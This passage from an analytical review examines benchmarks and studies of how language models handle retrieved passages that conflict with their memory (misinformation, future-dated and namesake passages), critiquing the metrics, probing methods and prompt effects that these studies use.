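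The false-alarm rates in this example are invented, and the 3B model may correctly leave most true passages unflagged. But something other than skill probably explains much of the gap. Qwen's misinformation scores are 73 per cent for the 3B model, then 14, 69 and 57 per cent as the models get larger. Gemma's go from 37 to 56 to 43 per cent. The team sees a general trend for larger models to detect misinformation better, which holds for the two Llama models but hardly for Qwen or Gemma. Differences in how readily each model answers "yes" would explain these uneven scores more easily than a 7B model understanding less than a 3B one. Because the order of the options varied, a model that favoured the first option would have scored near 50 per cent. The 7B model scored 14 per cent, so it usually chose "no" regardless of the order.

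GPT-4o flagged 88.20 per cent of misinformation passages about facts it had failed to give when asked without a passage. It might have had other information that made the claims unlikely, or detected invented surveys and studies. But the language model that wrote the misinformation also wrote the true passages, which may have sounded just as artificial. If GPT-4o was reacting to the writing, it would have flagged many of the true passages too.

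But a fixed rate of "yes" answers cannot explain why scores differ between kinds of conflict. A model that answered "yes" for 73 per cent of passages, whatever their kind, would score 73 per cent on all three. Qwen2.5 3B scored 93 per cent on temporal passages and 64 per cent on semantic ones, so something in the passages affected its answers.

### Future dates as a giveaway

In temporal passages, the date is an obvious possible clue. The Deterding passage describes events of 2039 and 2043 in the past tense and ends with what he is doing "today". It also places his birth in the late twentieth century, which makes him at least 38 when he starts his undergraduate degree. Even a reader who had never heard of Deterding could tell that nobody had reported these events.

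The bracketed figures in the table support this explanation. If models recognized temporal passages by comparing them with the original fact, they should do much worse when they haven't learned that fact. Averaged over the twelve models, detection was lower by about 4 percentage points for temporal passages, 7 for misinformation and 11 for semantic passages when the model hadn't learned the fact. Qwen2.5 14B flagged 99.29 per cent of temporal passages when it had learned the fact and 99.26 per cent when it hadn't.

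The team could have tested this by giving the same passages past dates, or by including true passages about scheduled future events. Without such tests, the high temporal scores are not evidence that models can recognize an outdated page, because an outdated page contains no impossible date.

The semantic scores have a different problem. Deterding's semantic passage still describes an interface designer who works on how people interact with computers. Only the word "American" and a Californian birthplace suggest that he is someone else, so many readers would take the passage for a false biography of the same man. But if he is a second Sebastian Deterding, "no" would be a reasonable reply, and MisBench counts it as a miss.

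### Flagging a passage and using its answer

The team also tested how often models adopt the answer given in a single passage, as ConflictBank did. The memorization ratio was below 20 per cent for every model, so more than four in five of the counted answers followed the passage, even though the prompt told the models to choose "according to your own knowledge" and offered "Not sure" as an option.

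Several of the models had flagged more than 90% of the temporal passages when asked a yes-or-no question about them. The same model could label a passage about 2039 as misinformation in one conversation and take its answer from a similar passage in another. The yes-or-no question directs attention to whether the passage is true, but a question about Deterding's education doesn't. Models seem to need that prompting. Some of the flags may be habitual, in which case the models noticed fewer conflicts than the flags suggest.

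The team found that models flagged temporal passages most often and were less persuaded by them than by misinformation or semantic passages. Su and colleagues got a slightly different result for Llama 2 70B, which was persuaded a little more often by temporal passages than by plain misinformation. So even a close copy of the experiment doesn't reliably reproduce the order of those two. Semantic passages were persuasive in both experiments.

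In a third test, each prompt contained a correct passage and a conflicting one in random order. The team measured "evidence tendency", the number of original answers minus the number of substituted ones, divided by their sum. This equals twice the memorization ratio minus one, so a ratio of 65 per cent becomes a tendency of 0.30. Models generally preferred the passage that agreed with their knowledge, and this preference grew with model size, whereas in ConflictBank it shrank.

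The team concluded that models are better at comparing passages than at judging one alone. But the second passage also puts the correct answer in the prompt, with several hundred words supporting it. Even a random choice between the two answers would raise the ratio from less than 20 per cent to 50 per cent.

The style of a passage also affected whether models adopted its claims. Encyclopaedia entries and texts with scientific references misled the models most on questions about a single fact, while news reports and very confident prose misled them most on questions that chain two facts.

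*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* contains a confusion similar to ConflictBank's use of "sensitive". Its breakdown by topic gives figures for Llama and Qwen models that closely match their detection rates, but the paper treats high figures as signs of harm. It describes temporal misinformation as having the greatest impact and Qwen2.5 7B as more susceptible to it than Llama 3 8B. If the figures are detection rates, Qwen flagged temporal passages more often than Llama did.

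### Choosing a passage when the question names a year

Yang and colleagues tested a more demanding skill, working out an answer from several passages that disagree. Their dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 items of six kinds, including 1,004 with misinformation, 960 with temporal conflicts and 1,000 with shared names, which the team calls "ambiguity". The other three kinds involve faulty reasoning, different levels of detail and different points of view.

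Some of the misinformation items started as scientific claims with supporting or opposing sentences from research abstracts. GPT-5 wrote opposing findings in the same style and was instructed not to simply insert "not". One question asks whether the drug metformin reduces established lung fibrosis in mice through a particular enzyme. The first passage correctly reports that it does, but the other two falsely report contrary findings, so going with the majority would give the wrong answer. The other misinformation items come from ConflictBank.

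To make time explicit in the temporal items, the team took passages from ConflictBank, attached a date to each statement and had GPT-5 write a question about a specific year. They took more items from web searches that Cattan and colleagues had collected. Because a date can change which answer is right, two people checked every ConflictBank item. One question is "Which university did Alvaro Mata attend in 2030?" A passage about the early 2000s places him at Cleveland State University. A news report dated 15 December 2038 is about his 14 years at Macquarie University in Sydney, which would have begun in 2024, so the expected answer is Macquarie.

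The model can reason in writing before it answers, which ConflictBank's test did not allow. Yang and colleagues then count how many final answers are correct.

| Model | Misinformation, accuracy | Temporal, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.0% | 49.7% |
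| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5% | 19.5% |

Six of the seven models did better on temporal conflicts. With about a thousand items of each kind, chance could produce a difference of roughly 4 points, and the advantage was larger than that for all six except Llama 3.1 70B. The seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, did clearly worse on temporal conflicts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, are much stronger than the models in ConflictBank and MisBench, but they still got about a third of the temporal questions and between 38 and 61 per cent of the misinformation questions wrong.

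The two columns measure different abilities, though. For the question about Alvaro Mata, the prompt contains everything a model needs. It has to subtract 14 from 2038 and determine that 2030 falls within the period. For the metformin question, the passages look equally scientific and nothing in them reveals which are false, so a model needs outside knowledge of mouse studies. When the false claim concerns an obscure person from ConflictBank, a model with no prior information about him can only guess between the passages. One would therefore expect models that interpret text well but have learned a limited number of facts to score lower on misinformation.

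Yang and colleagues scored faithfulness, the share of claims in a response that the supplied passages support, as well as accuracy. On misinformation, Gemini had the highest faithfulness of the seven models, 89.9 per cent, but the second-lowest accuracy. A model that accurately repeats false passages would score this way, although the paper doesn't check whether Gemini did this.

MisBench and ContextConflict also reward opposite behaviour towards future dates. A model earns a point in MisBench for dismissing a passage about 2039 as misinformation, but it would lose a point in ContextConflict for dismissing the 2038 news report about Mata. The Mata item may also be ambiguous, because his 14 years at Macquarie seem to be employment as a researcher. A careful model might object that he did not "attend" the university in 2030. Every ConflictBank passage was given a date, which web pages often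 lack, so the temporal scores measure how models do under favourable conditions.

### Why the score for shared names belongs on another scale

For questions about shared names, Yang and colleagues measure how evenly a summary draws on the passages, rather than accuracy. In one item, the question is what Peter Cusack is known for, and the two passages describe a London musician who makes albums from wildlife recordings and an Australian rugby league player. They want the summary to cover both men.

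They calculate this in three steps. First, a small language model (Llama 3.2 1B) calculates the probability of the summary given every possible combination of the passages, including none. Each passage's contribution is the gain in probability from adding it, averaged over all the combinations it could join. This average is called a Shapley value, from a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. Second, they set negative contributions to zero and convert the rest into shares that add up to one. Third, they calculate the Gini coefficient of the shares, which economists use to measure income inequality, and rescale it so that 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one passage has the entire share.

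With two passages, the score is the larger share minus the smaller. If a summary drew 70 per cent of its content from the musician's passage and 30 per cent from the rugby player's, its score would be 0.40, reported as 40. Human raters agreed with the measure about as well as they agreed with each other.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most even summaries, with a score of 20.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 24.3 and GPT-5 at 26.1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.5. Lower scores are better here, whereas higher scores are better for accuracy, so these numbers can't show whether models handle shared names better or worse than temporal conflicts. More importantly, an even summary can be wrong. A response that credited the rugby player with the wildlife albums and the musician with a grand final could score well by drawing on both passages equally. An uneven summary might be correct if one passage had more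 worth reporting.

### Looking for the conflict inside the model

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict that a model's answers might not reveal. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next. They tested whether the hidden states contain enough information to tell a prompt with conflicting passages from one without, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B.

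The method has four steps:

1. For each conflicting prompt, make a consistent partner by removing passages. For misinformation, only the correct passages stay. For temporal conflicts, only those that fit a single date stay, and for shared names only those about one person.
2. Feed both prompts to the model and record the hidden states at every layer.
3. For each layer, train a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as a sign of conflict. Training adjusts the weights until conflicting prompts tend to get high totals. The language model itself does not change.
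4. Test the probe on prompts it has not seen. For temporal conflicts, each round used 1,536 prompts for training and 384 for testing.

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen conflicting prompt gets a higher total than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For most kinds of conflict, the score passed 0.85 in the middle and later layers. Scores for temporal conflicts and shared names neared their peaks in the earliest layers, while scores for misinformation did so later. The order was similar in gpt-oss-20b.

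Yang and colleagues explain that dates and names are visible on the surface of the text, whereas a model needs knowledge or reasoning to see that a scientific finding is false. This is plausible, especially since they added the dates themselves. But the number of reasoning steps needed to find a conflict is a poor guide to how early a probe can detect it. By their own count, 93.5 per cent of the temporal conflicts take at least two inferences to find and none of the conflicts over shared names do, yet probes detected both kinds early.

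The experiment does not exclude the simpler explanation that a probe could score well by detecting the prompt's length or the presence of a second passage. Removing passages to make the consistent partner shortens the prompt, and because temporal items have 2.26 passages on average, the partner will usually have just one. Misinformation prompts also become shorter, so if length were equally easy to detect in them, they should have been just as separable in the early layers. But length may have been a weaker clue in those prompts, because the scientific evidence in many of them is only a sentence or two, while ConflictBank's passages are several hundred words long. A better partner would keep the number and length of passages the same and replace the conflicting passage with one that agrees.

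The team also measured how much of the variation in hidden states among prompts falls along the ten directions in which they differ most. Compared with the consistent partners, this share was higher for temporal conflicts, lower for shared names, and almost unchanged for misinformation. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model reduces a temporal conflict to something like an ordering of events, while a shared name activates several interpretations in parallel. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

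Even if the probes do detect conflict, the model may not use that information when it answers. The researchers chose the probe's weights, and the model's later layers may not respond to the same combination of activations. For example, probes could read temporal conflicts from the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, yet the model answered only 19.5 per cent of the temporal questions correctly.

Detecting that two passages disagree is not enough for a model to choose the right one. The probes distinguish conflicting prompts from consistent ones, but they do not distinguish true passages from false ones, or passages about the musician from passages about the rugby player. To show that a model uses the information about conflict when it answers, an experimenter would have to alter that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. The correction Yang and colleagues propose alters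 hidden states, but it targets a preference for the first passage instead of the direction their probes found.

### The first passage or the last

The preference for earlier passages is strong when the passages concern different people or things that share a name. Measured by Shapley shares, the first passage accounted for 69.0 per cent of the content in Llama 3.1 8B's summaries. With just under three passages per item, an even division would give each about a third. All seven models favoured earlier passages to some degree, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

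Part of the first passage's advantage may come from the order of the original dataset, which could have put the best-known person first. Yang and colleagues therefore shuffled the passages. The first passage's share fell to 59.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, so about ten points seem to have come from which passages were first and the rest from the position itself. For gpt-oss-20b, the share after shuffling was 55.2 per cent. The team treats shuffling as a failed remedy because the first passage still dominated. Shuffling doesn't remove the position bias from any single answer, but over many questions it prevents the same kind of source from always benefiting.

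They found a similar bias towards the first passage in the hidden states. For each item, they averaged the states produced by each passage alone and compared this average with the state produced by all the passages together. The combined state should lie near the average if a model gives the passages equal weight, but it was shifted towards the first passage's state in every layer. This held for all six kinds of conflict, including misinformation and temporal conflicts, for which they don't break down the answers by position.

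ConflictBank found the opposite preference, with the larger models especially likely to choose the answer in the last passage. The two results are less contradictory than they look because the tasks differ. ConflictBank had the model pick one letter immediately after the last passage. ContextConflict had it write a few sentences covering all the sources, and a model that works through them in order may well spend most of a short answer on the first. The choice of models seems a less likely explanation, since Llama 3 70B favoured the last passage in ConflictBank and its close relative Llama 3.1 8B favoured the first in ContextConflict. But those two models also differ in size, and neither paper ran both tasks on the same model, which would settle the matter.

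### Confidence in a wrong answer

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *CAN LLMs DETECT THEIR CONFABULATIONS?* (a confabulation is a fluent but incorrect answer), found that a model often becomes more confident in its answer when a passage conflicts with its memory, though one might expect less confidence if it registered the conflict. In their opening example, Qwen2.5 7B names Joe Biden when asked who is president of the United States. When given a sentence claiming that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it names Oliver Trump, with stronger internal scores than for its first answer.

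The main experiment tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two standard question collections. GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible but misleading passages. Each model answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with a correct one and 15 times with a misleading one. With a misleading passage, the models often answered the same question wrongly nearly every time. The researchers then selected the questions where misleading passages had clearly led a model away from a right answer it could give unaided, meaning those it answered correctly more than 60 per cent of the time without a passage but less than 40 per cent of the time with a misleading one.

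To measure confidence, Zhou and colleagues used the raw scores that a model gives to candidate next words before it converts them into probabilities. They took the K highest scores, a₁ to a_K, and calculated:

uncertainty = K ÷ ((a₁ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1))

High scores therefore mean low uncertainty. The scores average the lowest values within each answer, which come from the words the model was surest about. If the models had noticed the conflict, their uncertainty should have risen when they switched to the wrong answer. Instead it stayed low, and for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B it fell.

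This measure of confidence is unusual because it depends on how high the top scores are. Suppose K is 2 and the top scores are 20 and 10. The uncertainty is 2 ÷ 32, or about 0.06. If the scores rise to 40 and 30, it falls to 2 ÷ 72, or about 0.03. But the model is still exactly as likely to choose the first word over the second, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Some of the extra confidence might therefore come from a general rise in scores when the prompt contains words for the model to copy.

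The instructions matter too. For the answers with passages, Zhou and colleagues adapted a prompt from Microsoft's documentation that tells the model to answer strictly from the sources provided. A model following this prompt can justifiably assign high confidence to "Oliver Trump" as the answer in the source, but that answer will mislead anyone who reads it as a statement about the world. All the misleading passages were false statements about the right subject, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outdated page or a namesake's biography would have the same effect.

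The same researchers compared ways of predicting whether a model's answer is right, apparently without adding any passages. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models' judgements of their own answers scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on the scale used for the conflict probes, only slightly better than chance. Probes trained on the hidden states scored between 0.69 and 0.79.

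## Explanations of the difference and the experiments that test them

In Su and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 70B adopted the passage's answer more than 90% of the time for every kind of conflict, and it did so more often when the passage was about a namesake than when it stated a plain falsehood. Most proposed explanations come from experiments with false passages. They can explain why the adoption rate is high, but an explanation of why it is higher for some kinds of conflict than others must identify a difference between the three kinds of passage.

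### Less to resist

One explanation is that models accept a claim more readily when it is compatible with what they remember. A claim about a novelist called Anne Hathaway (a semantic conflict) or about a prize in 2033 (a temporal conflict) can be true alongside what a model remembers about the actress Anne Hathaway's Emmy. If so, models should adopt passages with temporal or semantic conflicts more often than misinformation, such as a false report about the actress.

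Bayes' rule, a formula for how far evidence should change the probability of a claim, shows how this could work. Suppose a passage asserts its claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false, and let p be the probability that a reader gave the claim beforehand. Then:

probability after reading = 0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

For a claim that flatly contradicts what the reader remembers, p might be 0.05, which gives 0.045 ÷ 0.064, or about 0.70. For a claim about a change over time, which the reader considers quite possible, p might be 0.4, which gives 0.36 ÷ 0.372, or about 0.97. These inputs are invented, so the results are not findings about models.

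A reader who always gives the likelier answer would adopt the claim in both cases, since 0.70 and 0.97 are both above one half. With a passage this reliable, the reader keeps the original answer only when p is below about 0.02, so the explanation works only if more of the misinformation claims have a p below that value. The result also depends on how much the reader trusts the source. If a passage asserts false claims with probability 0.2 instead of 0.02, the two probabilities become 0.19 and 0.75, and the reader would reject the contradiction but accept the change.

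It is doubtful that models weigh evidence this way. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which applies norms from Bayesian epistemology to language models, reports that the models' confidence tended to fall when they received conflicting evidence, but the effect was not statistically significant. This result gives the analogy little support but doesn't rule it out.

The explanation is also incomplete, because a compatible claim, though easier for a model to accept, gives it less reason to change its answer. A reader could believe everything the passage says about the novelist and still answer "Emmy", because the question may be about the actress.

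Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this point in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, although they tested single sentences rather than retrieved passages. They phrased each of 3,462 false claims, such as London being the capital of France, in 19 ways. They counted a model as adopting this claim only if it then said both that London was the capital and that Paris wasn't. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true while Paris remains the capital, and models adopted claims significantly less often in this form than in most others. But "Suppose London is the capital of France" doesn't contradict Paris being the capital either, and suppositions were among the phrasings that most often led models to adopt the claims.

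Asking someone to suppose something invites them to answer as if it were true, whereas reporting someone's belief doesn't. The model may treat semantic passages like suppositions and take the question to be about the person in the passage, as in a reading test. If so, its lack of objections to the passage would explain only part of the difference.

The temporal results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. In ConflictBank, Llama 2 70B adopted temporal passages only 1.7 percentage points more often than misinformation, and in MisBench models adopted them less often than misinformation. The explanation could still hold if a report from 2039 written in the past tense has a very low prior probability. That prior would need to be measured separately, for example by asking the model beforehand how likely the claim is, because otherwise one could assume whatever prior fits the results.

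### Claims close to what the model expects

Models might adopt believable claims more often, whether or not the claims contradict a fact learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* by changing correct answers by different amounts. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, years, names and places, each with a page that contained the answer. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, for example from "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

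One question is about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It adopted 45 mg when the passage gave that figure, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3 mg or 300 mg. Across the benchmark, the model adopted altered values less often the further they were from its own answer.

The models also differed greatly from one another. The table covers cases where the model's unaided answer was right and the passage was wrong. Its last column gives the memorization ratio calculated from the first two columns.

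| Model | Kept its answer | Adopted the passage's | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 27% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 28% |

The abstract's statement that models override correct knowledge more than 60 per cent of the time holds for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 but not for the other four models. All six ratios are far above those for ConflictBank's Llama and Qwen models, which are under 10 per cent. The absurd alterations must account for some of the difference, since a benchmark with more names like "Blob Lawnface" would give higher ratios.

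Longpre and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2021 when they replaced answers with ones of the wrong type. If the original answer was a number or date and the substitute was a name, their model kept the original at least 83 per cent of the time.

Models also adopted the passage's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence for the three models whose token probabilities were available, by averaging the probabilities of the words in the answer each model gave without the passage. A 10-point rise in this average went with a 4.5-point drop in adoption for the kind of question with the strongest effect, and a 1-point drop for the kind with the weakest.

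The models did not make full use of this information. Wu and colleagues took whichever of GPT-4o's answers, with or without the passage, had the higher probability, and accuracy rose from 61.5 to 69.3 per cent. Because the two sets of probabilities have very different distributions, they also tried comparing percentiles, and accuracy reached 75.4 per cent. These results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a misleading passage can raise a model's confidence.

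Models should also be less likely to accept false statements about familiar subjects. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models gave the right capital clearly more often for countries that people write about more. The pattern disappeared in Qwen3 32B, the largest model they tested, perhaps because it was trained on so much text that it had learned even rarely mentioned capitals well.

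If expectation drives adoption, models should adopt answers from semantic passages more often, because the new description fits the substituted answer. Temporal passages keep the old description, so models should adopt their answers only slightly more often than those in misinformation. Llama 2 70B's results fit this explanation better than the idea of less resistance, because the increase over misinformation was much larger for semantic passages than for temporal ones. But *ClashEval* tested altered answers, and extending its findings to altered descriptions is an inference. It has no namesakes, and its altered years are wrong answers to questions about when something happened, not claims that are true at another time.

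An experiment could separate the expectation and compatibility explanations by testing believable claims that contradict the model's memory against unlikely claims that don't. One passage could falsely report that the actress Anne Hathaway had won a Tony, and another could describe a dentist of the same name who had won a Hugo. If the model accepted the Tony claim more often, that would favour expectation, while accepting the Hugo claim more often would favour compatibility.

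### Fluent passages and crude word swaps

In early experiments, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages and found that models often repeated the answer they had memorized, which made the models seem stubborn. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps themselves caused this. One of their examples states that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. The name has been changed to London, but the rest of the sentence still describes Washington.

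Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a complete passage for each false answer. They first asked each of eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 70B, to answer a question from memory and write down the supporting background. A separate program checked that both the model's text and ChatGPT's counter-passage supported their respective answers. The team also discarded questions where a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, which happened up to 17 per cent of the time. The model's answers to the remaining questions were therefore fairly stable, even if some were wrong.

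When the passages had only had names swapped, the models still tended to keep their original answers, even though they were instructed to follow the passage. This tendency was strongest in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The models became highly receptive to the passages when ChatGPT had written them fluently. When the prompt contained evidence for both answers, the models leaned towards the answer they had learned in training, as the models tested in ConflictBank later did.

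Fouilhé and colleagues recently repeated a version of this comparison. Their crude text was a single false sentence instead of a damaged paragraph, and their fluent text was a passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. All 31 models adopted the claim more often from the passage than from the sentence. The median increase was 19 percentage points, and the range was 1 to 57.

A passage is also longer than a sentence, so Fouilhé and colleagues placed 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. This raised adoption from 29 to 93 per cent in Pythia 2.8B, a model from 2023, but lowered it by 28 percentage points in Qwen3 4B and by 39 in the base version of Ministral 3 3B. Length alone therefore can't explain why the passage worked on every model.

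Repetition could explain more of the difference. When Fouilhé and colleagues merely stated the false sentence twice, every Pythia model chose the false answer between 85 and 97 per cent of the time. The fluent passages in this dataset also repeat their claims. One describes the footballer Lionel Messi as a professional basketball player, mentions his time in the NBA and then adds that he plays basketball. The team reports the repetition test only for Pythia, so how much repetition contributes in newer models is unknown.

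Fluency explains why ConflictBank's models adopted so many answers of every kind, but it doesn't explain the ranking by itself, because the same model wrote all the passages. The Washington Monument example suggests a way to extend the idea. A false report about the actress may still mention her films, which are cues for the Emmy, while a passage about a novelist need not contain any such cues. Temporal passages are also about the actress, so they would contain the same cues as misinformation. Removing every mention of her films from the false report would test this explanation.

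### Relevance above credibility

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied what models respond to when web pages conflict. They used questions on which real web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each prompt contained one page arguing yes and one arguing no, and each pair was tested in both orders. A page's win rate was the share of its prompts in which the model gave the answer the page argued for.

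The team then had a language model edit the pages. Making a page more relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially, even when the edit only added an opening line saying the text was about that question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" Among the unedited pages, those more similar to the question also tended to have higher win rates for every model except GPT-4.

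Models could not report these preferences. When Wan and colleagues asked them to rate how convincing a page was, the ratings had little to do with which pages' answers the models adopted. MisBench found a similar gap between models' stated judgments of a passage and its effect on their answers.

These results show that models neglect credible style. They don't show whether models also neglect credible sources, because Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates and instructed models to use only the text provided. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of sources. It gave 13 models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair were identical except for one fact, and each was attributed to a different invented source. Because the subjects were fictional, parametric memory could not affect which fact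 a model chose.

The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The order stayed the same when models could also choose a third option, that the question couldn't be answered. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

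This preference for official sources gave way easily. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two from social media and measured how far the answer probabilities moved compared with a contest of one against one:

| Social media side | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points |
| One table listing both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

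Showing a table twice reversed every model's preference, even when both copies came from the same person. Adding a second user's name to a single copy had far less effect. So the models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who endorsed it. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore their original preference.

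Together, the two studies suggest that a clear source label can determine which passage a model favors when the passages are otherwise equal, but that relevance and repetition often have more influence. On real pages, the source is a small detail among hundreds of words.

This explanation predicts high adoption in all three conflicts whenever a passage matches the question, and a namesake's biography matches a bare name as well as the right person's does. It does not predict how the three conflicts rank when the question contains neither a date nor a description. But it fits ConflictBank's test with more specific questions, where mentioning the year or the "American writer" made the conflicting passage the more relevant one, and adoption rose sharply.

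### Training to answer from the supplied text

Developers train many models on tasks where the answer is in the prompt, such as reading comprehension, so models may have learned to look for it there. The clearest support comes from older systems trained specifically to answer questions from retrieved passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) revisited Longpre and colleagues' results with Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that reads many passages at once. When its training included several passages per question and these usually contained the answer, its memorization ratio was below 3.6 per cent on one question collection and 8.5 per cent on another. When the retrieved passages contained the answer less often, the system relied more on memory. The reliance on memory that Longpre and colleagues had observed therefore came partly from how their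 models had learned to use passages.

For chatbots, the natural comparison is between a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further on requests and good responses. If this further training rewards answers taken from the prompt, tuned models should adopt more false claims from it than base models do. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found that the tuned version adopted fewer in three pairs of models. The table gives the percentage of prompts in which each model adopted a false claim.

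| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more resistant to a single false sentence, but most of this resistance disappeared when the claim came in a coherent passage. Retrieved text is more like a coherent passage than a single sentence, so tuning may offer little protection in a RAG system.

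Du and colleagues also found that base models generally adopted false sentences at least as often as tuned ones. The exception was Qwen3 8B, whose tuned version adopted them 18.1 per cent more. Fouilhé and colleagues, who took their false claims from the same dataset as Pandere and colleagues, also obtained mixed results. Post-training lowered the share of answers given from memory by 12.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and by 5 points in Ministral 3 Reasoning, a version trained to reason before answering, but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral 3 Instruct. Two teams using different prompts thus found that Qwen3 8B became more inclined to follow the prompt after tuning. The effect seems to depend on what a developer's training data reward, not on instruction tuning itself.

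For the last set of results, Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the formatting that chatbots normally receive, and limited its output to ten tokens. This makes the comparison with base models fair, but the results are weaker evidence of how the tuned versions behave in use, especially those meant to reason before answering.

To find the parts of the model that tuning affects, Pandere and colleagues also examined attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. When they suppressed the five heads that most strongly promoted the claim in the prompt, adoption of single-sentence claims fell by 83 percentage points in the base version of Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Suppressing random heads in the later layers changed almost nothing. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning, so training appears to have changed how strongly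 they act. Most of them are in the upper half of the network, well after the early layers where Yang and colleagues' probes could already detect temporal conflicts and shared names. Pandere and colleagues used only false claims, so their work doesn't show whether these heads also affect the choice between a remembered answer and one about a namesake.

If training taught models a general habit of answering from the prompt, they would adopt claims from all three types of conflicting passage more often, and to a similar degree. To produce ConflictBank's ranking, training would have to teach something narrower that favours semantic passages, such as the assumption that a question is about whoever the passage describes. Measuring how often base and tuned models adopt misinformation and semantic passages would show whether the gap between the two passage types grows with tuning.

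### The wording of the prompt

Small changes in wording can outweigh everything discussed so far. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about a capital the same and varied what followed it. When they asked a question in the usual form, Qwen3 14B never gave the capital it had learned in training. When they had it complete the sentence "The capital of Poland is", with the appropriate country each time, it gave the remembered capital 71 per cent of the time. With "Of course" in front of that sentence, the figure was 95 per cent. Qwen3 32B went from 2 to 95 per cent between the question and "Of course". (The abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect of phrasing, but the results for all 31 models include this larger one.)

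"Of course" may make common knowledge a more likely continuation, since people rarely write it before a surprising claim. But most of the change in Qwen3 14B came from dropping the question, which suggests that the question form leads the model to take its answer from the preceding text. The oldest models in the study, from the GPT-2 family, varied by only 7 to 16 points across the phrasings.

Explicit instructions also affect how often a model adopts the retrieved answer. Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which forbade the use of prior knowledge, with a loose one, which asked for reasonable judgement. Under the loose prompt, the model adopted the retrieved answer less often, and adoption fell faster as the model's confidence in its own answer rose.

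Benchmarks are hard to compare because wording affects the results and their prompts differ in how strongly they tell models to rely on the passage. The gap between misinformation and semantic conflicts was less than 6 points for Llama 2 70B, while a change of phrasing shifted Qwen3 14B's result by 95 points. A ranking obtained with one prompt might well change with another.

### Evidence from all three conflicts and from misinformation alone

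Only the less-resistance explanation is based mainly on comparing all three types of conflict. ConflictBank and MisBench both make that comparison, but their results for temporal passages differ, and neither separates the effect of a passage's compatibility with the model's memory from the effect of its believability.

Most of the evidence on the role of expectation comes from tests with false answers. Passages with semantic conflicts provide indirect evidence, through the descriptions that make their claims more believable. MisBench presents all three types of conflict in six styles, but every style is fluent. Fluent passages have been compared with crude swaps and bare sentences only for false claims.

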